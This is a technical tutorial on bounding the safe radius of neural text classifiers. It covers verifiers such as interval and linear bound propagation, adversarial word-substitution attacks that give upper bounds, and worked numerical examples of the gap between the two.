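# How tight are robustness bounds for language classifiers? Measuring the gap between upper and lower bounds

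## The safe radius of a text and the two bounds around it

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most text classifiers today are neural networks, and a small change to the input, such as replacing one word with a near-synonym, can flip a neural network's label even though a human reader would see no reason for it. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. They often measure how robust a classifier is on a particular text by how far the text can move before the label changes. This distance is called the safe radius of the text.

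Computing the safe radius exactly takes too long for a realistic network, so researchers usually bound it from above and below. A verifier is a program that proves that no change within a certain distance affects the label, which gives a lower bound. An attack is a program that searches for a change that does affect the label, and the distance to any such change is an upper bound. The closer the two bounds are, the more precisely we know the radius. A wide gap may mean that the classifier is fragile, the proof is weak, or the attack missed a closer example, and we can't tell which from the bounds alone.

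### From words to a label

A neural network computes with numbers, so a lookup table first replaces each word with an embedding, a vector of, say, 50 numbers. A text of m words becomes a list x = (x_1, …, x_m) of these vectors. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) rescales every coordinate to lie between 0 and 1, so the possible inputs form a box with a known diameter.

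The network turns the list into one score per class, f_1(x), f_2(x) and so on, and the label is the class with the highest score. If classes tie for the highest score, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) chooses the one with the smallest index, so every input has exactly one label. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score among the other classes, and the label does not change as long as the margin stays above zero.

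### Measuring the change

Most published radii use one of three norms (ways to assign a length to a vector). The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change in any coordinate. A change of (−0.3, 0.4) therefore has length 0.7 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 0.4 in L-infinity. For every vector, the L-infinity norm is at most the L2 norm, which is at most the L1 norm.

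Other distances compare the texts themselves instead of their embeddings. The Hamming distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions at which their words differ. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements of characters or words that turns one text into the other, so it also covers a dropped letter or an added word. A Hamming distance of 1 can correspond to a short or a very long distance in the embedding space, so there is no fixed conversion between Hamming distance and embedding distance.

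Papers differ in how they measure distance when several words change at once. La Malfa and colleagues join the vectors of all perturbed words into one long vector and measure how far it moves. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, allow each perturbed word its own ball of radius ε. In L2, four words that each move by 0.1 produce a joint change of length 0.2, so with four perturbed words, the joint radius can be up to twice the per-word radius for the same model and text. In L-infinity, the two methods give the same radius.

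### The definition, and a case with an exact answer

Fix a classifier, a text x, a set I of word positions that may change, and a norm. The safe radius is

r(x) = inf { ‖x′_I − x_I‖ : x′ equals x outside I, and x′ gets a different label }.

Here x_I denotes the vectors at the positions in I, and "inf", the infimum, is the minimum distance or, if there is no minimum, the value that the distances approach. There may be no minimum because an input exactly on the boundary between two classes can keep the old label. La Malfa and colleagues define the same number as the largest ε for which every vector within distance ε keeps the label, and call it the maximal safe radius. If no admissible vector changes the label, the radius is infinite.

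For a linear classifier, the radius has a closed-form expression. Suppose there are two classes and the input is two numbers. Let the margin, the score of the predicted class minus the score of the other, be g(z) = 3z_1 + 4z_2 + b, with weights (3, 4) and g(x) = 2 at the input x. A change (δ_1, δ_2) shifts the margin by 3δ_1 + 4δ_2, so the radius is the length of the shortest change that brings that sum down to −2.

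- In L2 the cheapest route runs straight against the weight vector, whose length is √(9 + 16) = 5. Each unit of distance removes 5 units of margin, and the radius is 2/5 = 0.4. The change (−0.24, −0.32) reaches the boundary.
- In L-infinity both coordinates may move by the full allowance, so each unit removes 3 + 4 = 7. The radius is 2/7, about 0.286.
- In L1 the coordinates share one allowance, and spending all of it on the larger weight is best. Each unit removes 4, and the radius is 2/4 = 0.5.

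*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gives the general rule that the safe radius is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights, where the dual of the p-norm is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. With more than two classes, the safe radius is the smallest result over all rival classes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the two-class version under the name "normalized margin".

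The same classifier on the same input thus has a radius of 0.286, 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the norm. The spread is much larger in higher dimensions. With 50 coordinates of equal weight, the L1 radius is 50 times the L-infinity radius, so a radius means very little unless its norm is stated.

### Why the exact radius is out of reach

Most of the theory concerns networks built from ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off ReLUs, the network is a linear function, and linear programming finds the nearest label change in L1 or L-infinity. But n ReLUs can lead to 2^n patterns, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex*. Their aircraft collision-avoidance networks had 300 ReLUs each, which gives about 2 × 10^90 patterns. Their solver skips most of these in practice, but checking a single input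 to a network of that size can still take a few hours, according to Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*.

Katz and colleagues also claimed that deciding whether some input in a given region produces a given kind of output is NP-complete. A proposed solution to such a problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the proof. Katz and colleagues had guessed an input and run the network on it, without bounding how many digits the guessed numbers might need. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the on/off pattern and solve a linear program, which also gives the missing bound. They also showed that the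 problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output.

Approximating the radius with a guaranteed error can also be hard. Weng and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a lower bound on the L1 radius within a factor of roughly ln n of the true value for every ReLU network with n neurons. When n is 10,000, ln n is about 9.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are also difficult to analyze because their attention heads mix information between words. Each head compares a "query" vector from one position with "key" vectors from the others. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that computing the exact worst case of a single head is NP-hard with only two words, if each word's vector can vary within a box and the query varies too. The exact worst case can be computed efficiently if the query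 is fixed or each word has a finite list of substitutes, but this result covers only one of the many heads in a classifier.

These are all worst-case statements. Particular networks and texts can be easy, and the linear classifier above is one example.

### What a proof gives and what a witness gives

Suppose a verifier proves that every vector within distance 0.1 of a text keeps the label. Then the nearest label change is at least 0.1 away, so 0.1 is a lower bound on the safe radius. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a region that contains a label change, and only then is its number guaranteed to be a lower bound. Zero is always a sound lower bound but a useless one, so Weng and colleagues ask for a bound that is both "certified" and "non-trivial". They contrast this with CLEVER, an earlier score from some of the same researchers, which estimates a lower bound from sampled gradients.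 Such an estimate can exceed the true radius.

An attack can establish an upper bound on the safe radius without a theorem. If it finds a text with a different label at distance 0.6, the radius cannot exceed 0.6, because the radius is the smallest such distance. La Malfa and colleagues changed a network's label for the film-review sentence "this is art paying homage to art" from positive to negative by replacing "art" with "graffiti". Anyone with the model can run both sentences, compare the labels and measure the distance. In this sense an upper bound is certified, and with less work than any lower bound. However, finding one misclassified input doesn't rule out closer ones, so Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, call the upper bound from an adversarial example loose.

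Complexity theory has a counterpart to this asymmetry. If a label change exists, there is always a short proof of it. Wurm classifies the opposite problem, deciding whether every input in a region behaves as required, as co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. So unless NP = co-NP, which few expect, some true claims that every input behaves as required have no short proof.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CLEVER, defines β_U as an upper bound if an adversarial example exists at distance *at least* β_U. This should be *at most* β_U, because as printed, a distant adversarial example would make any smaller β_U count as an upper bound.

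When their search found no successful substitution for a word, La Malfa and colleagues used the diameter of the embedding space as the upper bound, although they had no adversarial example to support it. The bound is still correct if some vector in the box changes the label, since nothing in the box is further away than the diameter, but if none does, the radius is infinite and the bound is false. This can happen, because for single words in some IMDB film reviews they proved lower bounds above the diameter, which means that no replacement for that word can change the label. When no adversarial example exists within the search distance d, Wu and colleagues instead set the radius to a value just above d and state that the true radius is greater than d.

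### From a margin to a radius

Verifiers usually bound the margin first and derive the radius from it. One route uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the difference between two scores never changes by more than L per unit of distance. After a change δ, the predicted class c still leads a rival class j by at least

f_c(x) − f_j(x) − L‖δ‖,

which is positive whenever ‖δ‖ is smaller than (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L. The smallest of these ratios over all rivals is a lower bound on the radius. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, states a margin theorem of this type for any p-norm. Hein and Andriushchenko improve on the single global constant. They take the steepest slope inside a ball of radius R around the input, accept that the resulting bound cannot exceed R, and choose the R that gives the best result. In their experiments the local constants were up to eight times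 smaller than the global ones.

For the linear classifier above, L is exactly 5 in the L2 norm, so the bound is 2/5 = 0.4. If a verifier could only prove that L is at most 20, the bound would be 2/20 = 0.1, which is loose but valid. If someone estimated L from samples and got 4, the formula would return 0.5, which is wrong because it exceeds the true safe radius of 0.4.

The other route is to search over the radius. For a chosen ε, Shi and colleagues compute a lower bound on the margin over all inputs within ε. If the bound is positive, no input within ε changes the label, so ε is a lower bound on the safe radius. The search tries a larger ε after a success and a smaller one after a failure. In the linear example, the smallest margin within L-infinity distance ε is 2 − 7ε, which reaches zero at 0.286. A cruder verifier might prove only 2 − 10ε, perhaps because its relaxation (the replacement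 of nonlinear operations by simpler bounds) loses accuracy. It would certify only radii below 0.2. At ε = 0.25 it would return −0.5, while the true smallest margin is +0.25. A negative margin bound therefore shows that the proof failed, but it is no evidence that a label change exists.

### The nearest vector and the nearest word

So far the perturbed words could move to any point in the embedding space, but most of those points belong to no word. La Malfa and colleagues note that their ball contains both meaningful texts and texts that make no sense. It also contains vectors that correspond to no text at all. The continuous radius is therefore the distance to the nearest vector that changes the label, while the discrete radius is the distance to the nearest substitution of real words that does.

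The discrete radius is never smaller than the continuous one, because every permitted substitution is also a point in the continuous space, and the minimum over some of the points cannot be lower than the minimum over all of them. The linear classifier from earlier has a continuous L2 radius of 0.4. Suppose the vocabulary offers two replacements. The first shifts the embedding by (0.3, −0.4), a distance of 0.5. This is outside the continuous radius, but the margin falls only to 1.3, so the label doesn't change. The second shifts the embedding by (−0.5, −0.3), a distance of about 0.58, and changes the label because the margin falls to −0.7. The discrete radius is therefore about 0.58. If the second word were removed from the vocabulary, no replacement would change the label, so the discrete radius would be infinite, while the continuous radius would still be 0.4.

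For the same words, positions and norm, this gives a chain:

proved lower bound ≤ continuous radius ≤ discrete radius ≤ distance to any word-substitution witness.

A lower bound proved for the continuous space also holds for words, and a witness made of real words gives an upper bound on both radii. A witness that is only a vector gives an upper bound on the continuous radius but not on the discrete one. La Malfa and colleagues report average bounds for single-word changes to film-review sentences, using 50-dimensional GloVe embeddings, a common type. On a scale where the diameter of the embedding space is 1, the lower bound averages 0.007 and the upper bound 0.646. The difference between the two radii explains part of this gap, because the lower bound comes from a proof about vectors and the upper bound from a search over words. Even a perfect verifier and a perfect attack could therefore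 leave a large gap.

### Other quantities with upper and lower bounds

Verification papers use "upper bound" and "lower bound" for several quantities, often on the same page. Whether a proof gives an upper or a lower bound depends on the quantity.

| Quantity | A proof supplies | A concrete input supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Safe radius of one text | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| Smallest margin within a fixed region | Lower bound | Upper bound |
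| Largest value of an output within a fixed region | Upper bound | Lower bound |
| Share of test texts that are robust to a fixed perturbation | Lower bound (certified accuracy) | Upper bound (accuracy under attack) |

Ataei's certificates belong in the third row. Each is a proven upper bound on one head's output in a chosen direction, and its "gap" is the certificate minus the true maximum, in units of output. Such a certificate can still help bound the radius if the output is a rival class's score minus the predicted class's score. An upper bound below zero then means that the rival never outscores the predicted class within the region, so the region's size is a lower bound on the radius.

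Bounds on a single neuron mean something different from bounds on the safe radius. The ReLU verifier of Weng and colleagues proves a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's value over all inputs in the region. Because a neuron takes different values on different inputs, l and u differ even when both are exact, whereas the radius is a single unknown number, so exact bounds on it would be equal.

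## Computing the lower bound

The search outlined above must bound the margin at each trial radius. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) describes the full procedure for CROWN, a verifier that others later extended to recurrent networks and transformers. For a text classifier, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose the words that may change, a norm and a trial radius ε. All other words keep their exact embeddings.
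2. Work through the network from input to output. For each neuron, compute a range that contains every value it can take while the input stays within ε.
3. Use these ranges to compute a lower bound on the margin over each rival class.
4. Raise ε if the bound is positive for every rival, lower it if not, and stop when the largest success and the smallest failure are close together.

Step 3 works best on the difference between two scores. Suppose the predicted class scores 3 + t and a rival scores 1 + t, where t can be anything from −2 to 2. Bounding the scores separately gives at least 1 for the first and at most 3 for the second, and so a lower bound of −2 on their difference, even though the difference is always 2. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend subtracting the two classes' weights in the last layer and bounding the resulting score difference as a single number.

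Step 4 uses bisection. No formula gives the radius directly, because the ranges in step 2 depend on ε and the verifier must recompute them for each trial. Each run halves the remaining interval, so ten runs narrow an interval of length 1 to about 0.001. If the program reports the last ε that succeeded, not the midpoint of the final interval, a poor search can only make the answer smaller than necessary, because each success is a complete proof for its own ε.

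Verifiers differ mostly in step 2, and a small network is enough to show how. It has two inputs and two ReLUs, and its margin is

g = 2 + ReLU(z_1 + z_2) − ReLU(z_1 − z_2).

At the input (1, 0) the margin is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, and the exact safe radius in L-infinity is 1. The arguments of the two ReLUs differ by 2z_2, and a ReLU never changes faster than its argument, so the margin is at least 2 − 2|z_2|, and so it stays positive while |z_2| < 1. The margin reaches zero at (1, −1), which is at distance 1 from the input.

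### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps only a minimum and a maximum for each number. To find the minimum of a weighted sum, it uses the minimum of each input with a positive weight and the maximum of each input with a negative weight. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP applies it to both ends of the range.

With ε = 0.5 in the small network, z_1 lies in [0.5, 1.5] and z_2 in [−0.5, 0.5]. Both ReLUs then have the range [0, 2], and IBP gives a lower bound of 2 + 0 − 2 = 0 on the margin. It can therefore certify only radii below 0.5, half the true value. The bound is loose because IBP combines two worst cases that cannot occur together, since the first ReLU reaches 0 only when z_1 is 0.5 and the second reaches 2 only when z_1 is 1.5.

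IBP also ignores the shape of the ball around the input. The smallest box around a ball of radius ε is the same in L1, L2 and L-infinity, although the L1 ball fills only a tiny part of that box in high dimensions. This is why the IBP radii that Shi and colleagues report for their transformers are identical in all three norms.

The method takes little compute, however, and is easy to extend to new operations. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, derived the rules for operations used in text models. The minimum and maximum of a product of two ranges are always among the four products of their endpoints. A softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, gives a word its largest weight when that word's score is at its maximum and all the others are at their minimum. They also start from a list of allowed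 substitutes for each word instead of a ball. They draw the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the substitutes, and one pass of IBP then covers every combination of substitutions, about 10^31 for the median film review in their data. The box also contains many vectors that belong to no word, so they train an extra layer that moves the embeddings so that a box fits them more closely.

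### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation avoids IBP's contradictory worst cases by bounding each neuron with functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. The weighted sums in a network are already linear. A ReLU is linear too if its range [l, u] lies entirely on one side of zero. If l is negative and u is positive, the verifier needs a relaxation, and Zhang and colleagues place the ReLU between two straight lines:

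αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the curve. The lower line passes through the origin, and every slope from 0 to 1 is valid. The verifier similarly bounds smooth functions, such as the sigmoid, with tangents and lines through the endpoints.

The verifier then applies back-substitution, starting with the margin as a function of the last hidden layer. To get a lower bound, it replaces each neuron with its lower line where the neuron's coefficient is positive and its upper line where the coefficient is negative. This gives a linear function of the previous layer. The verifier repeats the step until the function depends only on the input.

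Take ε = 0.75 in the small network. Both ReLUs now receive values in [−0.5, 2.5], so both need lines. The first has a positive coefficient and gets the lower line with α = 1. The second has a negative coefficient and gets its upper line, with slope 2.5/3, or about 0.833. After substitution,

g ≥ 1.583 + 0.167z_1 + 1.833z_2.

At (1, 0) the right-hand side is 1.75. To find its minimum over the whole ball, the verifier uses the dual norm, as in the exact formula for a linear classifier. If w is the vector of weights and ‖w‖_q its dual norm, the minimum of w·z + c over all z within distance ε of x is

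w·x + c − ε‖w‖_q.

The dual of the L-infinity norm is the L1 norm, which equals 0.167 + 1.833 = 2 here. The margin is therefore at least 1.75 − 0.75 × 2 = 0.25, so the network is robust at this radius. IBP gives a lower bound of −0.5 for the same region, and the true minimum margin is 0.5.

Shi and colleagues give each word its own perturbation ball, so they compute the dual norm of each word's weights separately and subtract ε times the sum of these norms. If a single ball covers all the words jointly, the formula uses one dual norm of the concatenated weights instead.

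For ε between 0.5 and 1, the proved margin in this example is 2.5 − 3ε. A bisection between 0.5 and 1 succeeds at 0.75, fails at 0.875, succeeds at 0.8125 and converges to about 0.833. This lower bound is much better than IBP's 0.5 but still below 1.

### Products, softmax and attention

An ordinary layer multiplies varying inputs by constant weights, but an attention head also multiplies varying quantities by each other. It scores a pair of words by taking the dot product of their query and key vectors, and a perturbation can change both vectors. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which requires a division. The head then multiplies these weights by the value vectors, which also vary.

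Shi and colleagues bound each product xy between two planes. If x lies in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y], then

l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y.

Both inequalities hold because the product of two nonnegative numbers is nonnegative. The lower plane comes from (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 and the upper plane from (x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0. Shi and colleagues prove that no other pair of bounding planes leaves less volume between the planes and the surface xy over the rectangle.

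For x and y in [1, 3], the lower plane is x + y − 1 and the upper plane is 3x + y − 3. At the centre, where x = y = 2, they give 3 and 5, while the true product is 4. If both ranges shrink to [1.5, 2.5], the new planes give 3.75 and 4.25 at the same point. Halving the ranges cuts the slack, the distance between a plane and the true value, from 1 to 0.25. The slack of the lower plane is exactly (x − l_x)(y − l_y). Both factors scale with the ranges, so halving both ranges quarters the slack.

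Planes preserve the link to the input. Suppose the same input controls both factors, x and y, so that y = 4 − x. The product then stays between 3 and 4. IBP uses only the two ranges, both [1, 3], and returns [1, 9]. The lower plane becomes x + (4 − x) − 1 = 3, which is the product's true minimum. The upper plane becomes 2x + 1, which can be as high as 7. Shi and colleagues keep only this upper plane. A second one, x + 3y − 3, has the same volume over the square, and using both would limit the product to 5.

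To bound the softmax, the verifier bounds each exponential with lines, adds up the bounds, bounds the reciprocal of the sum, and multiplies the result by each exponential. The smallest gap between a plane and x/y can lie in the middle of the region instead of at a corner, so Shi and colleagues had no closed formula for bounding the division directly and used these steps instead. A tangent below e^x can fall below zero, and if the lower bound on the sum reached zero, its reciprocal would have no upper bound. They therefore place the tangent point less than 1 above the lower end of the range, which keeps the line positive throughout the range.

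Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives loose bounds on attention because it treats the softmax weights as independent. Suppose a head has two scores that each range over [−1, 1]. Each softmax weight can be anything from 0.12 to 0.88, but the two always sum to 1. If both value vectors contain a 1 in some coordinate, the head outputs exactly 1 there, while IBP returns a range from 0.24 to 1.76.

Layer normalization causes a similar problem because it divides by a standard deviation, and the verifier may only be able to prove a lower bound close to zero for that deviation. Shi and colleagues removed the division from their models. For one-layer transformers trained on Yelp business reviews, the average certified L2 radius rose from 0.019 to 0.483, while accuracy barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.5%. However, the larger radius applies only to the altered models.

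### How slack accumulates

Suppose two products of the kind above, each with factors in [1, 3], feed into a third multiplication. Each has a true value of 4 at the centre, so the final result is 16. The verifier has only a lower bound of 3 for each product at the centre and a range of [1, 9] over the whole region. Its lower plane for the third multiplication is the sum of the two products minus 1, which gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. The slack has grown from 1 to 11. Of this, 2 comes from the earlier planes and 9 from the new plane, which is looser because it covers a range of width 8 instead of 2. If the factors lie in [1.5, 2.5] instead, the slack grows from 0.25 to about 4.2.

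In real transformers, too, lower bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP) shrink much faster with depth than those from linear propagation. Shi and colleagues computed radii for models with one, two and three layers, using ten correctly classified test texts for each and changing one word at a time. On Yelp, the average L2 lower bound from linear propagation falls from 0.483 to 0.149 and then to 0.072. The IBP bound falls from 0.00031 to 0.00000022 and then to 0.0000000007. The linear bound is about 1,600 times as large as the IBP bound with one layer and about 100 million times as large with three.

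Most of the fall in the lower bound probably comes from the bound getting looser with depth, because the upper bounds from word substitution stay between 1.0 and 1.1 at all three depths. Deeper models could also be more fragile, since each depth is a separately trained network.

### Forward or backward

Back-substitution propagates linear bounds backward. In forward propagation, the verifier writes each neuron's bounds as functions of the input as soon as it reaches that neuron, then uses them to build the next layer's bounds. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi et al., 2020) implemented both methods for arbitrary network structures, so users no longer have to derive the bounds by hand for each architecture.

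Backward propagation tends to be tighter because it lets terms cancel. Suppose two neurons both copy an earlier neuron h, and the output is the difference between them, which is always zero. Forward propagation gives each copy a lower function L and an upper function U, so its lower bound on the difference is L − U, which is usually negative. Backward propagation adds the coefficients of h, which gives 1 − 1 = 0, and returns exactly zero. Shi and colleagues argue more generally that forward propagation multiplies the difference between the upper and lower slopes by the absolute values of the weights at each layer, so nothing can cancel, while backward propagation keeps the weights' signs.

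A fully backward method is slow on transformers because every position depends on every other, so the method has to track all pairs of positions. Shi and colleagues combine the two directions. Their method works forward inside the attention layers and stores the resulting functions of the input. Everywhere else it works backward, and when it reaches the nearest attention layer, it inserts the stored functions and goes directly to the input. For a text of n words, this reduces the number of coefficient matrices by a factor of about n. They compared all three methods on the same small transformers, again with one perturbed word. SST is a set of film-review sentences.

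| Dataset | Propagation | Average L2 lower bound | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Forward | 0.599 | 12.4 |
| Yelp | Backward | 0.947 | 140.4 |
| Yelp | Combined | 0.946 | 26.0 |
| SST | Forward | 0.366 | 12.6 |
| SST | Backward | 0.439 | 178.8 |
| SST | Combined | 0.439 | 24.3 |

Each comparison uses the same model, texts and norm, so the differences come from the propagation method alone. On Yelp, purely forward propagation loses 37% of the radius. The combined method loses almost nothing and is more than five times as fast as the fully backward method. These models had a quarter of the hidden size of those in the main experiments, because the fully backward method required too much computation for anything larger.

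### Better slopes and smaller regions

The slope α of the lower ReLU line can be chosen freely. Fast-Lin, the earlier ReLU verifier of Weng and colleagues, gives it the same slope as the upper line. Zhang and colleagues choose α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. On a seven-layer image classifier with 1,024 neurons per layer, this choice raised the average L2 bound by 26%, from 0.059 to 0.075, and the computation time from 12.6 to 21.8 seconds.

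The slope with the smallest area doesn't always give the largest radius. In the small network above, the area rule sets α = 1 and certifies a radius of 0.833. Setting α = 0 gives 0.5, no better than IBP. Fast-Lin's slope gives 0.890, the largest radius any slope can certify here. Some verifiers therefore optimize the slopes. Every α between 0 and 1 yields a valid proof, so a bad step only makes the bound looser. Xu and colleagues note that such refinements usually take much more computation.

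Even the best slope leaves a gap between 0.890 and 1. Branch-and-bound can close it by splitting the region and certifying each part. In the small network, one split is enough. Where z_1 − z_2 is negative, the second ReLU is zero and the margin is at least 2. Where it is positive or zero, the second ReLU equals its input and the bound becomes 2 + 2z_2, which stays positive for every ε below 1. Both parts are therefore certified up to the exact radius.

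For larger networks, splitting can produce too many parts to check. Splitting on all n ReLUs gives the same 2^n on/off patterns as exact verification, and halving every coordinate of one 50-dimensional embedding creates 2^50 parts, about 10^15. A practical verifier therefore has to choose its splits carefully and stop early. If it stops before certifying every part, it has not proved the whole region robust at that ε, but any smaller radius it has already certified remains valid.

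### Verifiers for convolutional and recurrent networks

CROWN handled plain feed-forward networks, and much of the later work found lines or planes for other operations. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) covered convolutional networks, including pooling, batch normalization and residual connections. It uses the structure of convolutions to run up to 17 times as fast as earlier verifiers.

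Recurrent networks read a text word by word and carry a hidden state forward. The LSTM, a common type, controls this state with gates that multiply one varying quantity by another, so bounding it raises the same problem as bounding attention. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) say their method, POPQORN, was the first to certify such networks. It bounds the gate products with planes and propagates the bounds backward through the time steps. It can also bound the effect of perturbing a single word, which suits text better than a small change to every word. However, it finds the planes by gradient descent, which Shi and colleagues considered too slow for transformers, so they derived closed formulas instead. La Malfa and colleagues used CNN-Cert and POPQORN to compute the lower bounds in their study of text classifiers.

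*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) replaced POPQORN's bounds with zonotopes. A zonotope represents each number as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms that range from −1 to 1. A noise term shared by two neurons can cancel when the network subtracts one from the other. On a small recurrent network that reads images of handwritten digits as sequences, Cert-RNN's average radius was 1.86 times POPQORN's. On an LSTM for the same task, Cert-RNN took 2.66 minutes on average and POPQORN took 46.78. The paper reports this as 23 times faster, but the two times give a factor of about 18. It attributes POPQORN's looser bounds to interval arithmetic that ignores how variables are related. That describes IBP better than POPQORN, which carries linear functions back to the input, so the improvement may come more from better planes for the gates.

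Long texts are hard for all of these methods because each word adds another step at which slack can grow. Later work has tried to focus computation where it matters most. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) introduced a verifier that adjusts its planes for each input based on the property to be proved. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) starts from POPQORN's bounds and refines only the hidden neurons whose range crosses zero and that strongly influence the output. This certifies some inputs that POPQORN's bounds do not.

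### Checking that a lower bound is sound

Xu and colleagues prove that backward propagation is sound for any network without loops if the rule for each operation is sound. One wrong rule therefore invalidates every certificate that depends on it.

The simplest way to test a lower bound is to compare it with the upper bound from an attack. If the lower bound exceeds a valid upper bound for the same text, model, norm and perturbed words, something is wrong. Suppose a programmer mistakenly gives the second ReLU of the small network an upper line of zero. The verifier then reports a lower bound of 3 − 2ε on the margin and certifies every radius below 1.5. An attack that finds the input (1.1, −1.05), which is 1.05 away and has a margin of −0.1, exposes the error.

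A lower bound can pass this test and still be wrong, especially if the gap is wide. On the three-layer Yelp models, a bug that multiplied the average lower bound by ten would raise it from 0.072 to 0.72, still below the average upper bound of 1.09. A more sensitive test is to draw random inputs from the certified region, run the network on them and check that every neuron stays within its computed range. In the example with the faulty line, the original input alone reveals the bug, because the second ReLU outputs 1 on that input but its computed maximum is 0.

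Published formulas also need checking. Standard layer normalization requires a lower bound on x^2 for positive x. Shi and colleagues use a tangent line, which must stay above zero because they take a square root afterwards. They show that the tangent point must be at most 2l, where l is the lower end of the range, but their printed formula takes the larger of 2l and the midpoint of the range instead of the smaller. On the range [1, 5], this formula gives the line 6x − 9, which is −3 at x = 1. The line is still a valid lower bound on x^2, but the next step would have to take the square root of a negative number.

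A verifier with correct rules can still produce a wrong bound because of rounding. The proofs assume exact real numbers, while computers typically store about 7 significant digits in single precision and about 16 in double precision. If the true margin bound is slightly below zero, rounding errors can push the computed bound above zero, and the verifier then certifies a radius it has not proved. A careful implementation rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, or requires the computed margin bound to exceed the largest possible rounding error. The classifier also rounds when it runs, so a proof about the exact network may not hold for the program people use.

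Rounding can also make a correct certificate meaningless. The three-layer IBP radius is about 7 × 10^−10. If the embeddings are stored in single precision, a coordinate of magnitude 0.01 or more cannot change within that radius, because the gap to the next representable number is larger.

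## Finding the upper bound, and reading its average and spread

The verifiers above cover infinitely many vectors. If the perturbation set is a finite set of texts made by swapping words, a program can instead run the classifier on every text. This needs no relaxation, and the result accounts for rounding because the program runs the classifier itself. However, the number of texts grows so fast with the number of swaps that the program can often try only combinations of two or three swaps, and it needs an attack for larger combinations.

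*TextVerifier* (Sun and Ruan, 2023) combines exhaustive checking with an attack to bound the Hamming distance to the nearest label change, measured in words. La Malfa and colleagues instead use a tree search, and Shi and colleagues try every word in the vocabulary.

### Checking every swap

TextVerifier first excludes words that carry little meaning from the positions that may change. For each remaining word, it chooses a fixed number of synonyms by their similarity in embeddings that represent synonyms and antonyms better than ordinary ones do. It then works in rounds, starting with p = 1.

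1. Build every text that differs from the original in exactly p words, and run the classifier on all of them.
2. If any of these texts gets a different label, report p as both the lower and the upper bound and stop.
3. Otherwise, record p as the lower bound and search for a witness with more changes, which gives an upper bound.
4. Raise p by one and repeat.

With q replaceable words and z synonyms for each, step 1 covers C(q, p) × z^p texts, where C(q, p) is the number of ways to choose p words out of q. For 20 words with 10 synonyms each, this gives 200 texts for p = 1, 19,000 for p = 2 and 1.14 million for p = 3. Sun and Ruan give a larger formula, q!/(q − p)! × z^p, which counts each ordering of the same words separately. It gives 38,000 texts for p = 2 and 6.84 million for p = 3, so a program that followed it literally would check every three-word change six times.

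In their experiments, Sun and Ruan used 50 synonyms per word for short film-review sentences and 20 for other texts. With 50 synonyms, the 20-word example has 142.5 million texts for p = 3, so they limited both the length of the texts and the number of synonyms.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, use the same kind of exhaustive check. They prove that its running time is polynomial in the length of the text for any fixed number of swaps, but the exponent is the number of swaps. They tested BERT, a pretrained transformer with 110 million parameters, on IMDB film reviews, allowing only five synonyms per word. Proving that no single swap changes the label took about 3 seconds per review. For two swaps it took about 4 minutes, and for three almost 1.8 hours.

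The proof covers only the listed swaps, so it gives a lower bound on the discrete radius, not on the continuous radius that CROWN and similar verifiers bound.

### Searching for a witness

If no p-word change flips the label, TextVerifier reuses the scores from step 1. For p = 1, these show which synonym of each word weakens the prediction most. TextVerifier then builds a series of texts by adding these swaps one at a time, strongest first. It runs the classifier on the whole series at once and takes a text with a different label as the witness. For p = 2, it adds the strongest pairs of swaps instead of single swaps.

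A greedy search like this often changes more words than necessary. Suppose a review has a margin of 14, and the best swaps for three of its words lower the margin by 9, 8 and 7 on their own. The first two words express the same praise, so swapping both lowers the margin by only 10, while swapping the third always lowers it by 7. The search applies the swaps in order, and the margin falls to 5, then 4, then −3, so the label changes after three swaps. Swapping only the first and third words would also change the label, with a margin of −2.

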